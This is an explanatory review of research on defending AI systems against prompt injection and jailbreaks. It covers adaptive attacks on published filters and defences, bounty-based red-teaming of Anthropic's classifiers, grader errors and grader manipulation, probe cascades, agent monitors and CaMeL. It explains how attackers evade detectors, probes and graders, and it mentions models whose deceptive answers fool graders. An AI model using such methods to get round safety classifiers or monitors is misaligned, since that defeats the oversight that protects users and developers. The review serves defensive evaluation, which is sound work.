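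| | Static test | Search program | Anthropic's 2025 programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defence | None | For MELON, none in one test and the full design in another | A description of the system's architecture |
| Feedback | None | The agent's output and, for filters, the detector's score and verdict | The model's answers and, usually once, which of them had enough detail |
| Budget | One attempt per attack | Up to 800 attempts per scenario | An estimated 4,720 hours among about 183 people |
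| Success | The agent carries out the injected task | The agent carries out the injected task | Answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's |

### How an adaptive attacker searches

Most adaptive attacks repeat four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores the system's response to each, selects the most promising texts and uses them to guide the next proposals. Suppose the attacker wants an agent to email a stranger. At first the agent ignores the injected instruction. Then one version gets it to consider sending the email, although it doesn't send it, so the attacker continues from that version.

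The four kinds of attacker that Nasr and colleagues describe differ mainly in how they propose new attacks. Gradient methods such as GCG need white-box access because they use the model's parameters to estimate which tokens to replace. They also need a lot of computation. GCG usually runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens. These methods are unreliable on text, because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on a model. Nasr and colleagues used them against only one defence.

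In reinforcement learning, a program trains a language model on the scores of the attacks the model proposes. The model gets five rounds to improve a text, and the best of the five scores counts. Against DataSentinel, the model failed almost completely at first. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked, and it then improved quickly.

The search attacker keeps a pool of earlier attempts and leaves its language model unchanged. At each step, it shows Gemini 2.5 Pro some of these attempts with their results and prompts it for better versions. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a plain "failed" wouldn't show which attempts came closer to working. The pool keeps attempts of different lengths and styles so that the search continues to try other ideas after an early success.

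The fourth kind is people, over 500 of whom took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, and shorter successful texts earned more points.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacker they expected to work best against each of twelve published defences. Three of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds protective text that a program has optimised. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search attacker succeeded in 99% of scenarios against Spotlighting and 95% against Prompt Sandwiching. The reinforcement learning attacker had a 98% success rate against RPO.

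Another three, including MetaSecAlign, train the guarded model itself. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against the other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, the second of which trains a model to produce nonsense when its output turns harmful. (For StruQ, success only meant making the model print a chosen phrase.)

Four of the defences are filters, separate detectors that check text for injections. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

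| Filter | Static attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median attempts to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

Prompt Guard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of the static attack, so their failure against a stronger attacker is no surprise. PIGuard stopped the static attack completely, but the stronger attacker still had a 71% success rate. Although that figure has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, with about 80 scenarios, PIGuard also lowered the success rate on the three other models in the test by 26 to 39 points, so the protection is real. However, the agent completed about half as many harmless tasks with PIGuard as it did without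 a filter. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the protection would remain at a threshold with an acceptable false-positive rate.

The last two defences, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. DataSentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspect text. Nasr and colleagues took two of DataSentinel's original tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, and trained the attacker to make the guarded model do one when the user had asked for the other. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and the detector didn't flag the attack. The attacker's score included how likely the detector was to repeat the key, which was valuable help.

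MELON compares the agent's actions with those of a second run that lacks the user's request. Zhu and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 1.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. On the same model, the search attacker reached 76% without any information about MELON, by trying variations of its injections until some took effect only when the user's request was present. When it also had MELON's paper and code, it looked for such injections deliberately and reached 95%. Secrecy therefore lowered the attack success rate by only 19 percentage points.

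People did even better than the search program. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the program and the competition's participants attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, since up to 500 of them tried each scenario and the program ran once. The best of the three people who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two.

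### How much help the attackers had

The attackers who targeted the four filters saw each detector's score and whether it had raised a flag. A commercial service normally reveals neither. This advantage matters less for detectors that anyone can download, because an attacker can run a private copy and read its scores.

The attackers could also keep trying after repeated failures. A chatbot service could suspend an account after a dozen flagged prompts, but this would help less against injections, which arrive in a web page or email, because the attacker can test versions on their own agent before planting one.

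The filters were also weak by current standards. Three of the four are small classifiers based on BERT, a model design from before chatbots, and Google doesn't publish the design of Model Armor. The study didn't test a large guard model that reads whole exchanges, or a probe on the guarded model's activations. It says that attacks also got past combinations of filters, but reports no success rates for them. It left out agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks could not have succeeded against them. (Such agents suit fewer tasks.)

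The study was designed to test whether attackers can break a defence, not how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if someone with a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for a guarantee, but a company choosing between two imperfect detectors also needs to know which one takes more effort to break. The study can't rank the twelve defences because it tested them on different benchmarks. It does give strong evidence that a near-zero attack success rate in a static test is a very poor guide to how a defence will do against an attacker who adapts.

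### Paying people to break a defence

Anthropic's red-teaming programme measures effort more directly. For the 2025 test of its first classifiers, the company selected participants from 800 applicants and told them how the system was built. It paid more for jailbreaks that got the system to answer more questions from a fixed list about weapons, and paid out $95,000 in total.

To grade participants' answers, Sharma and colleagues first had a model without refusal training answer each question several times. A language model then compiled a rubric, a checklist of the important details in those answers. A grader counted how many of these details each participant's answer contained. If the answers from the model without refusal training averaged ten details, for instance, a participant's answer needed at least five to pass.

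By the time of the 2026 tests, the list had eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of them. To compare campaigns of different sizes, they calculate

discovery rate = 1,000 × high-risk vulnerabilities / attack queries.

The older system, with separate input and output classifiers, had 0.0187 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, or one for every 53,000 queries. The exchange classifier had 0.0088 per thousand, but that figure is based on only two vulnerabilities, so the difference could be due to chance.

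The rate also depends on who is attacking, because careless queries lower it as much as skilled ones do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, which excludes people using the free access for ordinary work. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows how a rate per attempt can mislead. Against one Gemini model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without Prompt Guard and 23.8% succeeded with it. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, but participants who had found a working text often kept submitting shorter versions to earn points, which can push the rate up.

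Changes to the programme also affect the rate. Before the later campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old ones and their rubrics for practice, and raised the maximum reward from $25,000 to $35,000. Questions differ greatly in difficulty. In 2025, the hardest of the ten was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30.

Rewards shape what participants look for. In 2025, participants earned the full amount for an answer with half the unrestricted level of detail, so they had no reason to improve it. The later rules added a 5% bonus for each further answer that reached 75% of that level. A paid programme tests a system only against the people who sign up. Outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for a system on which participants had found none, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

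The best 2025 reports used padded answers and toned-down questions, which exploited the grading more than they beat the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers target a system's weakest part, which in this case was the evaluation.

### When the grader is wrong

Tests with thousands of answers need an automatic grader, usually a language model, and its errors go straight into the reported success rate. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders on 596 answers that three people had each labelled. One was the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. The others were small general models that Gao simply asked for a verdict. The first column of the table follows from the other figures in the paper:

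| Grader | Answers marked harmful | Precision | Harmful answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority) | 45% | n/a | n/a |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 84% | 97% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 89% | 6% |

The same answers would give an attack success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the grader. The classifier had an advantage because its developers built this collection to validate it. Gao also didn't tune the instructions for the three general models, and larger models would probably do better.

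*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports much closer agreement for larger graders. GPT-4o marked 150 of 300 answers as unsafe, and people marked 136. On about 3,150 answers from Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by only two percentage points in the share they marked unsafe. Similar totals can hide errors that cancel out, but these graders clearly did better than chance. *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, found far less agreement, with two recent graders differing by about 30% in the success rates they gave for the same two models.

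Unusual answers may explain part of the difference. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected answers that four models had given under attack and kept only those that one grader had marked as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these answers and found 1,437, or 22%, to be harmful. They counted an answer as harmful even if it gave only partial help or instructions that wouldn't work. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other graders were right only slightly more than half the time.

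This doesn't mean that graders are no better than chance in general, because the collection included only answers that one grader had already judged harmful. It left out the plain refusals that any grader gets right. But the answers it did include are the ones that determine a reported success rate. Using a panel of graders didn't solve the problem. When all the other graders got an answer wrong, the remaining grader was right as little as 17% of the time, so a majority vote would often have confirmed the error.

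Attacks that try many times benefit most from false positives. An attack called best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and counts as successful if a single answer is marked harmful. The grader of Timm and colleagues wrongly marks 2.3% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks. If its errors were independent, 100 harmless answers would produce at least one false success 90% of the time. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after correction for grader errors. They recommend counting a success only after several answers to the same question have been flagged.

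### Manipulating the grader

A grader reads text that a model wrote under an attacker's influence, so the attacker can affect the verdict as well as the answer. Gao left harmful answers unchanged and surrounded them with harmless framing. At least one kind of framing reversed the verdicts of the three general models on 57% to 100% of the harmful answers they had previously recognised. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict on only 3.4%. But a short string that Gao optimised using the classifier's parameters reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the changed verdicts and confirmed that all of the answers were still harmful, although the framing at first misled one of them in two cases.

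Graders can also mark safe answers as unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, checked its grader on 500 answers and found that it had wrongly marked 43 safe answers as unsafe and missed only three unsafe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then explained the danger or suggested a legal alternative. Both kinds of grader seem to be influenced by how an answer sounds, so a model's style can change its measured safety.

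An attack program that uses a grader's score as its goal will exploit any flaw that raises the score, even if nobody intends it to. While attacking StruQ, the reinforcement learning program earned a high score by repeating a string many times, without achieving anything useful. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Schwinn and colleagues found that, according to human raters, answers did not become consistently more harmful as attack programs kept optimising.

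### Correcting a reported rate

The effect of a grader's errors is easy to calculate. If s is the true success rate, D the share of real successes that the grader finds and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then

reported rate = sD + (1 − s)F.

For Timm and colleagues' grader, D is 76.4% and F is 2.3%:

| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
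| 1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 6.0% |
| 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 40% | 31.9% |

The grader understates success rates above 8.9% and overstates those below it. If a defence cut the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, the grader would show a drop from 32% to 3%, a factor of about ten instead of 40. The defence would look less effective than it is, even though the grader misses almost a quarter of real successes.

Solving the equation for s gives the correction:

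s = (reported rate − F) / (D − F).

A reported rate of 32% thus corresponds to a true rate of about 40%. The correction works only if D and F apply to the answers in question, and they can vary a lot within one test. Timm and colleagues' grader missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity. With F at 2.3% in both, a true rate of 40% would be reported as 28% in biology and 37% in cybersecurity.

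Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision. This removes false successes but doesn't add real successes the grader missed. The HarmBench classifier misses few, and the correction lowers its rate from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% that people found. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the rate only slightly from 8%. Precision also changes with the true success rate. Timm and colleagues' grader would have a precision of 96% if 40% of attacks succeeded but only 25% if 1% did, so researchers can't apply the precision measured in one test to another.

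The safest method is to have people label part of the test. Suppose a grader marks 60 of 1,000 answers as harmful. People read all 60 and confirm 38. They also read a random quarter of the other 940 and find three harmful answers, which suggests about 12 among the 940. The estimate is 38 + 12 = 50 harmful answers, or 5%. If they had read only the flagged answers, they would have estimated 3.8%. Because the estimate of 12 is based on only three answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 7%. When a defence is strong, there are few flagged answers to read, but finding the harmful answers that the grader missed takes a large sample.

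### Harmful by what standard?

Human labels help only if people agree on what they are looking for. Tehabsim and colleagues examined 40 answers that HarmBench's grading had marked as harmful and found that only three contained harm that someone could act on. With a sample of this size, the true share could be from about 2% to 20%, but even 20% is far below the 84% precision that Gao measured for the HarmBench classifier.

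The two results are compatible because Gao's labels record whether the answer did what the request asked for, while Tehabsim and colleagues applied a stricter test of practical harm. A model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, like those in their study, can comply with a dangerous request and still produce nothing useful. Some of these useless answers may even be deceptive. Schwinn and colleagues cite work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) on models whose deceptive answers sound harmful enough to fool a grader.

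A developer who wants to know whether refusal training works should count every answer that complies, whether or not it is useful. The stricter standard, which counts only useful answers, is more relevant for estimating the danger to the public. Anthropic's rubrics fall between the two, because they count specific details but don't establish that the details are correct or that a beginner could use them.

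Tests of prompt injection can often measure success without judging what a text means. If the injected task is to send an email, a program can check whether the agent sent it. The AgentDojo results of Nasr and colleagues come from checks of this kind, which makes them more reliable than success rates based on a language model's verdicts. Even these checks sometimes failed during the competition, and human judges had to settle the appeals.

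## How should several detectors be combined?

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless exchanges, and a system blocks whatever either one flags. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, and the pair wrongly flags nearly 2% of harmless exchanges. If the second detector instead misses 60% of the attacks that the first one misses, 6% of attacks get past both.

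The system could also block an exchange only if both detectors flag it. In the table, "overlapping" means that the second detector repeats 60% of the first one's errors, on attacks and harmless exchanges alike:

| Rule | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, overlapping errors | Harmless flagged, independent errors | Harmless flagged, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
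| Flag if either does | 1% | 6% | 1.99% | 1.4% |
| Flag only if both do | 19% | 14% | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Compared with independent errors, overlapping errors let more attacks through when either detector can block, and cause more false alarms when both have to agree. In the earlier example of one million exchanges with 100 attacks, one detector would catch 90 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms. Adding a second detector whose errors overlap with the first's, and letting either one block, would catch four more attacks and add about 4,000 false alarms.

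### Averages and cascades

Both rules lose information because they turn each score into a yes or no before combining them. An ensemble can instead average the scores and apply one threshold to the average, so random errors in the individual scores partly cancel out.

Suppose again that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that each of two detectors alone misses 10% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent and the combined false-positive rate is also held to 1%, blocking when either detector flags an exchange misses 2.3% of attacks, while averaging the two scores misses 0.3%. If the random parts of the scores have a correlation of 0.6, averaging misses 4.4%.

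Averaging suits detectors that measure much the same thing, but it can cancel out a correct detection by a specialised detector. For example, a perplexity filter might give a string of gibberish a logit of 4 while a guard model gives it −6. The average is −1, so the string would get through. A detector that reliably catches one kind of attack should therefore be able to block text on its own, provided that it rarely flags harmless text.

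To save computation, a cascade runs a lightweight detector on every exchange and a more computationally demanding one only on the exchanges that the first flags. In the simplest version, the system blocks an exchange only if both detectors flag it. This keeps false alarms low, but the second detector can't catch anything that the first misses. Developers therefore set the first detector's threshold low, since a false alarm at that stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block the exchange by itself.

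If the first stage costs a fraction c of what the second costs, and escalates a share e of the traffic, then

cost relative to running the second stage on everything = c + e.

If a first-stage detector uses a third as much compute as the second stage and escalates 10% of traffic, the two together use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. If the first stage is instead a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the total is about 0.055 times. Both sets of figures come from systems that Anthropic built.

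### How Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues replace the separate input and output classifiers of 2025 with one exchange classifier. Attackers had got past the earlier classifiers by scattering the parts of a request or disguising the answer. The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, then reads the answer alongside the prompt, one batch of tokens at a time, as the guarded model writes it. The system stores its computations for the prompt so it doesn't repeat them for each batch.

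The change needed no new training method because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. Scattered requests often became recognisable once the guarded model began to answer, because it reassembled them in ways that resembled the ciphers the classifier had learned to block. However, a larger classifier now had to process every answer, which increased the defence's compute use by 50%.

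The team's next system was a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The second stage was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was a model about a third of its size and cost that escalated about 10% of traffic. By the formula above, the first stage accounts for 0.33 of the total cost of 0.43, or 77%, which matches the share the team reports. The system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, mostly because the newer second-stage classifier was by itself three times cheaper than its predecessor.

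Since the first stage was now the main expense, the team replaced it with a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had already found that such probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size, at almost no extra cost. In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

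final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × guard logit.

The design is a cascade whose second stage is an ensemble of the probe and the guard model. If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the guard model gives −3, the weighted sum is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, which corresponds to a probability of 0.44. If the guard model gives −1 instead, the sum is 0.65, a probability of 0.66. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would block only the second exchange, though the guard model alone would have passed both.

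The relative computation falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, consistent with the eightfold saving the team reports. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

### Did the newer systems resist attack better?

The table compares the four systems and includes the high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that work on most of the test questions) that red-teamers found. The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that discoveries are independent.

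| System | Guarded model | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) |
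| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) |
| Probe, then probe and guard model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) |

All four intervals overlap. We would expect between three and four vulnerabilities in the newest system's 198,000 queries at the oldest system's rate. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least as favourable to the newest one would occur by chance about one time in seven. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce so large an improvement over the oldest system less than 5% of the time. That is moderate evidence that reading the prompt and answer together helps. We can't tell from these counts which of the three newer systems is strongest.

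The campaigns also used different guarded models, questions and rewards, and the intervals don't account for these differences. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of guarded model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. The 2025 results support this. Anthropic reports that, on a model that already had safety training, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But nobody measured how much the new questions and rewards affected the later results.

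The team also points out that the quickest vulnerability to find in the newest system took 30 hours, longer than the quickest in any of the other three. But it was the only vulnerability found in that system, and the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery. The average for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours.

Outside experts broke the two-stage cascade after participants in the bounty programme had failed to find a universal jailbreak. The newest system withstood the programme too, over an estimated 1,736 hours, but the cascade's record suggests this is weak evidence that it would withstand experts. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product, wrote the questions and graded the answers.

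The newest system had a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% of the team's rebuilt version of the older design in the same study. Anthropic gets a larger reduction, 87%, by comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% of the 2025 system. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the newest system. The 0.05% is the share of exchanges flagged during a month of shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic without blocking it. The newest system's clearest advantage is therefore that it uses less compute.

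### Do the probe and the guard model make different errors?

The evidence for combining the probe with a guard model comes from the same static test that Cunningham and colleagues used for the probe alone, with every combination set to the same refusal rate. The probe and the Haiku-based guard model together let through the fewest attacks and did substantially better than either alone. Adding a second, smaller guard model to the Haiku-based one helped only a little, although the smaller model used far more compute than the probe.

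The team also compared how the detectors ranked the jailbreak attempts, using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two detectors rank all attempts identically. The correlation was lower between the probe and the guard model than between the two guard models. This fits the better result from combining the probe with the guard model, since a second detector helps most when it gives high scores to attacks that the first one scores too low.

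The team set the weights using the same test set it used to measure the success rates, which favours the combinations. This probably matters little, because equal weights did almost as well. A more serious limitation is that nobody had designed these attacks against the combination. The probe also learned from scores that another guard model had assigned to the training examples, so it may have inherited some of that model's mistakes.

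A cascade relies heavily on its first stage, because an attacker who keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold never reaches the guard model. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, a search program easily manipulated the model's internal representations, which Anthropic says are much harder for attackers to manipulate than a model's output. The middle-layer probe caught none of 300 prompts optimised to evade it, and even the highest-scoring one was well below the threshold. Vicuna is a small model from 2023, and Anthropic trained its probe on far more varied data, including disguised requests. But the experiment does show that reading activations gives no protection in principle against an attacker who can search for long enough.

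### Google's cascade and an academic one

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design at Google DeepMind. The probes screen users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed.

Google's cascade applies two thresholds to a probe's score. It passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one without further checks. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, whose verdict replaces the probe's. Anthropic's system, by contrast, escalates even the most suspicious exchanges and keeps the probe's score in the final decision.

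The separate results for the chosen probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, show why the combination can help:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attack requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Missed: publicly known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Flagged: ordinary harmless prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
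| Flagged: harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks and harmless security questions, and Flash did better on conversations and stories. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, its overall error was lower than that of either detector alone. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, presumably because Flash's wrong classifications then replaced correct ones from the probe. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. A fiftieth is less than 8%, so either the prompts sent to Flash were shorter than average or the two figures describe different settings.

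These comparisons are uncertain because the margins of error overlap for most settings. The overall error also depends on Google's weights, which count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The stories in the table are a mild version of such attacks, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in one attempt. Both detectors missed many of them.

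The Google study also shows how a weak first stage can undermine a cascade. A simple probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, some of around a million tokens. In a cascade, most of these attacks might never have reached the language model. The probe the team chose missed 3%. It averages the scores in each run of ten neighbouring tokens, weighting each token by its estimated relevance, and takes the highest average.

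*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested a cascade with no company's product at stake. Its probe reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to find conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of these conversations and the best language model detected 55%. The cascade sent the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. For a fixed computing budget, this did better than either detector alone. Adding a language model with 1 billion parameters helped even though it was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different errors.

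This supports combining probes with language models in general, but the study concerns risky topics rather than attacks. Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so those with scores near the median were the uncertain ones. In real traffic, nearly all of which is harmless, a conversation with a median score would be clearly harmless, and a service would need another rule for choosing what to escalate.

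A single probe can also work as a cascade. Oldfield and colleagues developed a probe that can compute its extra terms only for prompts whose classification is uncertain. Used this way, it performed as well as when it computed every term for every prompt, and it needed only slightly more computation on average than a linear probe.

### Testing the combination as a whole

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared what separate tests of safeguards predict with what happens when an attacker targets the whole combination. Their prediction assumes that a request gets through only if every member failed on that request in its own test. These are the attack success rates on Vicuna, each from 300 attempts:

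| Combination | Best member alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter and odd-token test | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two probes at different layers | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and protective system prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Odd-token test and vote over altered copies | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |

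No pair of safeguards did better than its stronger member alone. Combining the six weaker safeguards lowered the attackers' success rate to seven percentage points below the rate for the best of the six, less than half of the predicted improvement. In the full set, nearly all the protection came from the guard model. Attackers succeeded nine times in 300 attempts against the guard alone and seven times against all seven safeguards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

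The extra safeguards also blocked harmless prompts. Of 100 such prompts, the guard model alone left 26 unanswered, and the full set left 83 unanswered. At least one safeguard refused 60 of those 83 when used alone, but only the combination refused the other 23. This happened because some safeguards change the material that others process. For example, the protective system prompt makes the model more cautious, and the vote then runs on altered copies of an already cautious exchange. On a sample of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, which sound harmful but aren't, the full set refused 99.5%, while the unprotected model refused 16%.

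This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's because the detectors differed greatly in strength. Anthropic combined two detectors that each stopped most attacks. Most of the detectors in Alotaibi and Ahmed's set had almost no effect on the optimised attacks, and combining them couldn't make up for that. The study used small, old models and only single-turn jailbreaks, so its percentages don't carry over to current services, but its method does. A developer has to attack the assembled system and run harmless prompts through it, since testing the parts separately can overstate how many attacks the system stops and understate how many harmless prompts it blocks.

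### Asking a different question

Two detectors built from similar models can complement each other if they judge different things. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 configurations of monitors (detectors that follow an agent's work) on about 6,200 transcripts. Some transcripts contained a harmful request split into innocent parts, and others contained a prompt injection. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.95 on the split requests and 0.99 on the injections. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52 on the injections, which is close to chance.

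A content monitor fails here because, as with the hidden line in the CV, the injected order may be harmless in itself. Adding another content monitor would help little, but adding a monitor that compares the agent's action with its task would help a great deal. However, the near-perfect score applies to one well-known type of injection, and a language model wrote most of the transcripts, including the simulated tools' responses. An injection written to make the action look like part of the task would be harder to detect.

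Timing also matters, because stolen data can't be recalled. Pramod and colleagues count a flag as timely only if it falls in the window between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attacker's goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 would be too late, while one at message 1 would stop the agent before it had done anything wrong. All the monitors, even those with a high AUROC, timed their flags poorly on split requests. For injections, half of the windows were about two messages or shorter, so the monitor has to run before each action takes effect.

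### Measures that don't depend on recognising an attack

Developers can also design an agent so that an injection has little effect even if every detector misses it. The simplest way is to limit the agent's permissions, for example by not giving an email-sending tool to an agent that only summarises email. But such limits are coarse, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent allowed to send email for legitimate reasons can still leak confidential data in a plausible message.

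CaMeL, a design for agents, limits how information can flow between tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request and never processes untrusted material. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. A conventional program, the interpreter, carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before each tool call.

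Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting notes to the colleague named in them. The privileged model writes a plan to find the notes, extract the colleague's address and send the email. The notes contain a hidden instruction to use a stranger's address, and the quarantined model follows it and returns that address. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes. If the policy allows confidential files to go only to addresses in the company directory, the interpreter stops the email. It doesn't have to recognise the instruction as an attack, because it applies a rule about the data's origin and destination.

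According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo while the agent completed a comparable number of tasks. This protection is stronger than most detectors offer, and it still works when an attacker finds a new wording. But it depends on the quality of the policies, which someone has to write for each tool. The design also can't prevent the quarantined model from returning a false summary, since a summary can be false without any data going to the wrong place. Tasks are harder to plan in advance when the next step depends on what the agent reads. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the plans use a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it difficult to prove where information can flow.

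A person can approve or reject actions that no fixed policy settles, such as an unusual payment. They need to see the action itself, with the recipient and the amount, because an attacker may have influenced the agent's description of it. People can review only a limited number of alerts, so Pramod and colleagues fix the number of false alarms in advance and adjust the monitor's threshold to stay within it. If a service can review 500 of a million harmless exchanges, the monitor's false-positive rate can't exceed 0.05%. Asking for approval of every action would fill reviewers' time with routine steps, and people who approve hundreds of harmless actions are likely to stop checking them carefully.

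| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Any misuse of a tool that the agent doesn't have | Misuse of the tools it does have | The agent can do fewer tasks |
| CaMeL | Injections that change the plan or send data where the policy forbids it | False summaries, and flows that the policy allows by mistake | Policies for each tool, a second model and less flexible plans |
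| Human approval | Irreversible or unusual actions | Harm that the reviewer overlooks or can't recognise | Delay and the reviewer's time |

These measures do little against jailbreaks, because the user wants the harmful answer and would approve it. A chatbot therefore still depends on detectors and on the model's own refusals.

### When another detector adds little

Alotaibi and Ahmed express the benefit of a second detector as

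attacks newly stopped = m × (1 − r),

where m is the share of attacks that the first detector misses and r the share of those that the second misses too. In the opening example this is 10% × 0.4, or four percentage points. The second detector's own detection rate doesn't appear in the formula. What counts is how it does on the attacks that still get through.

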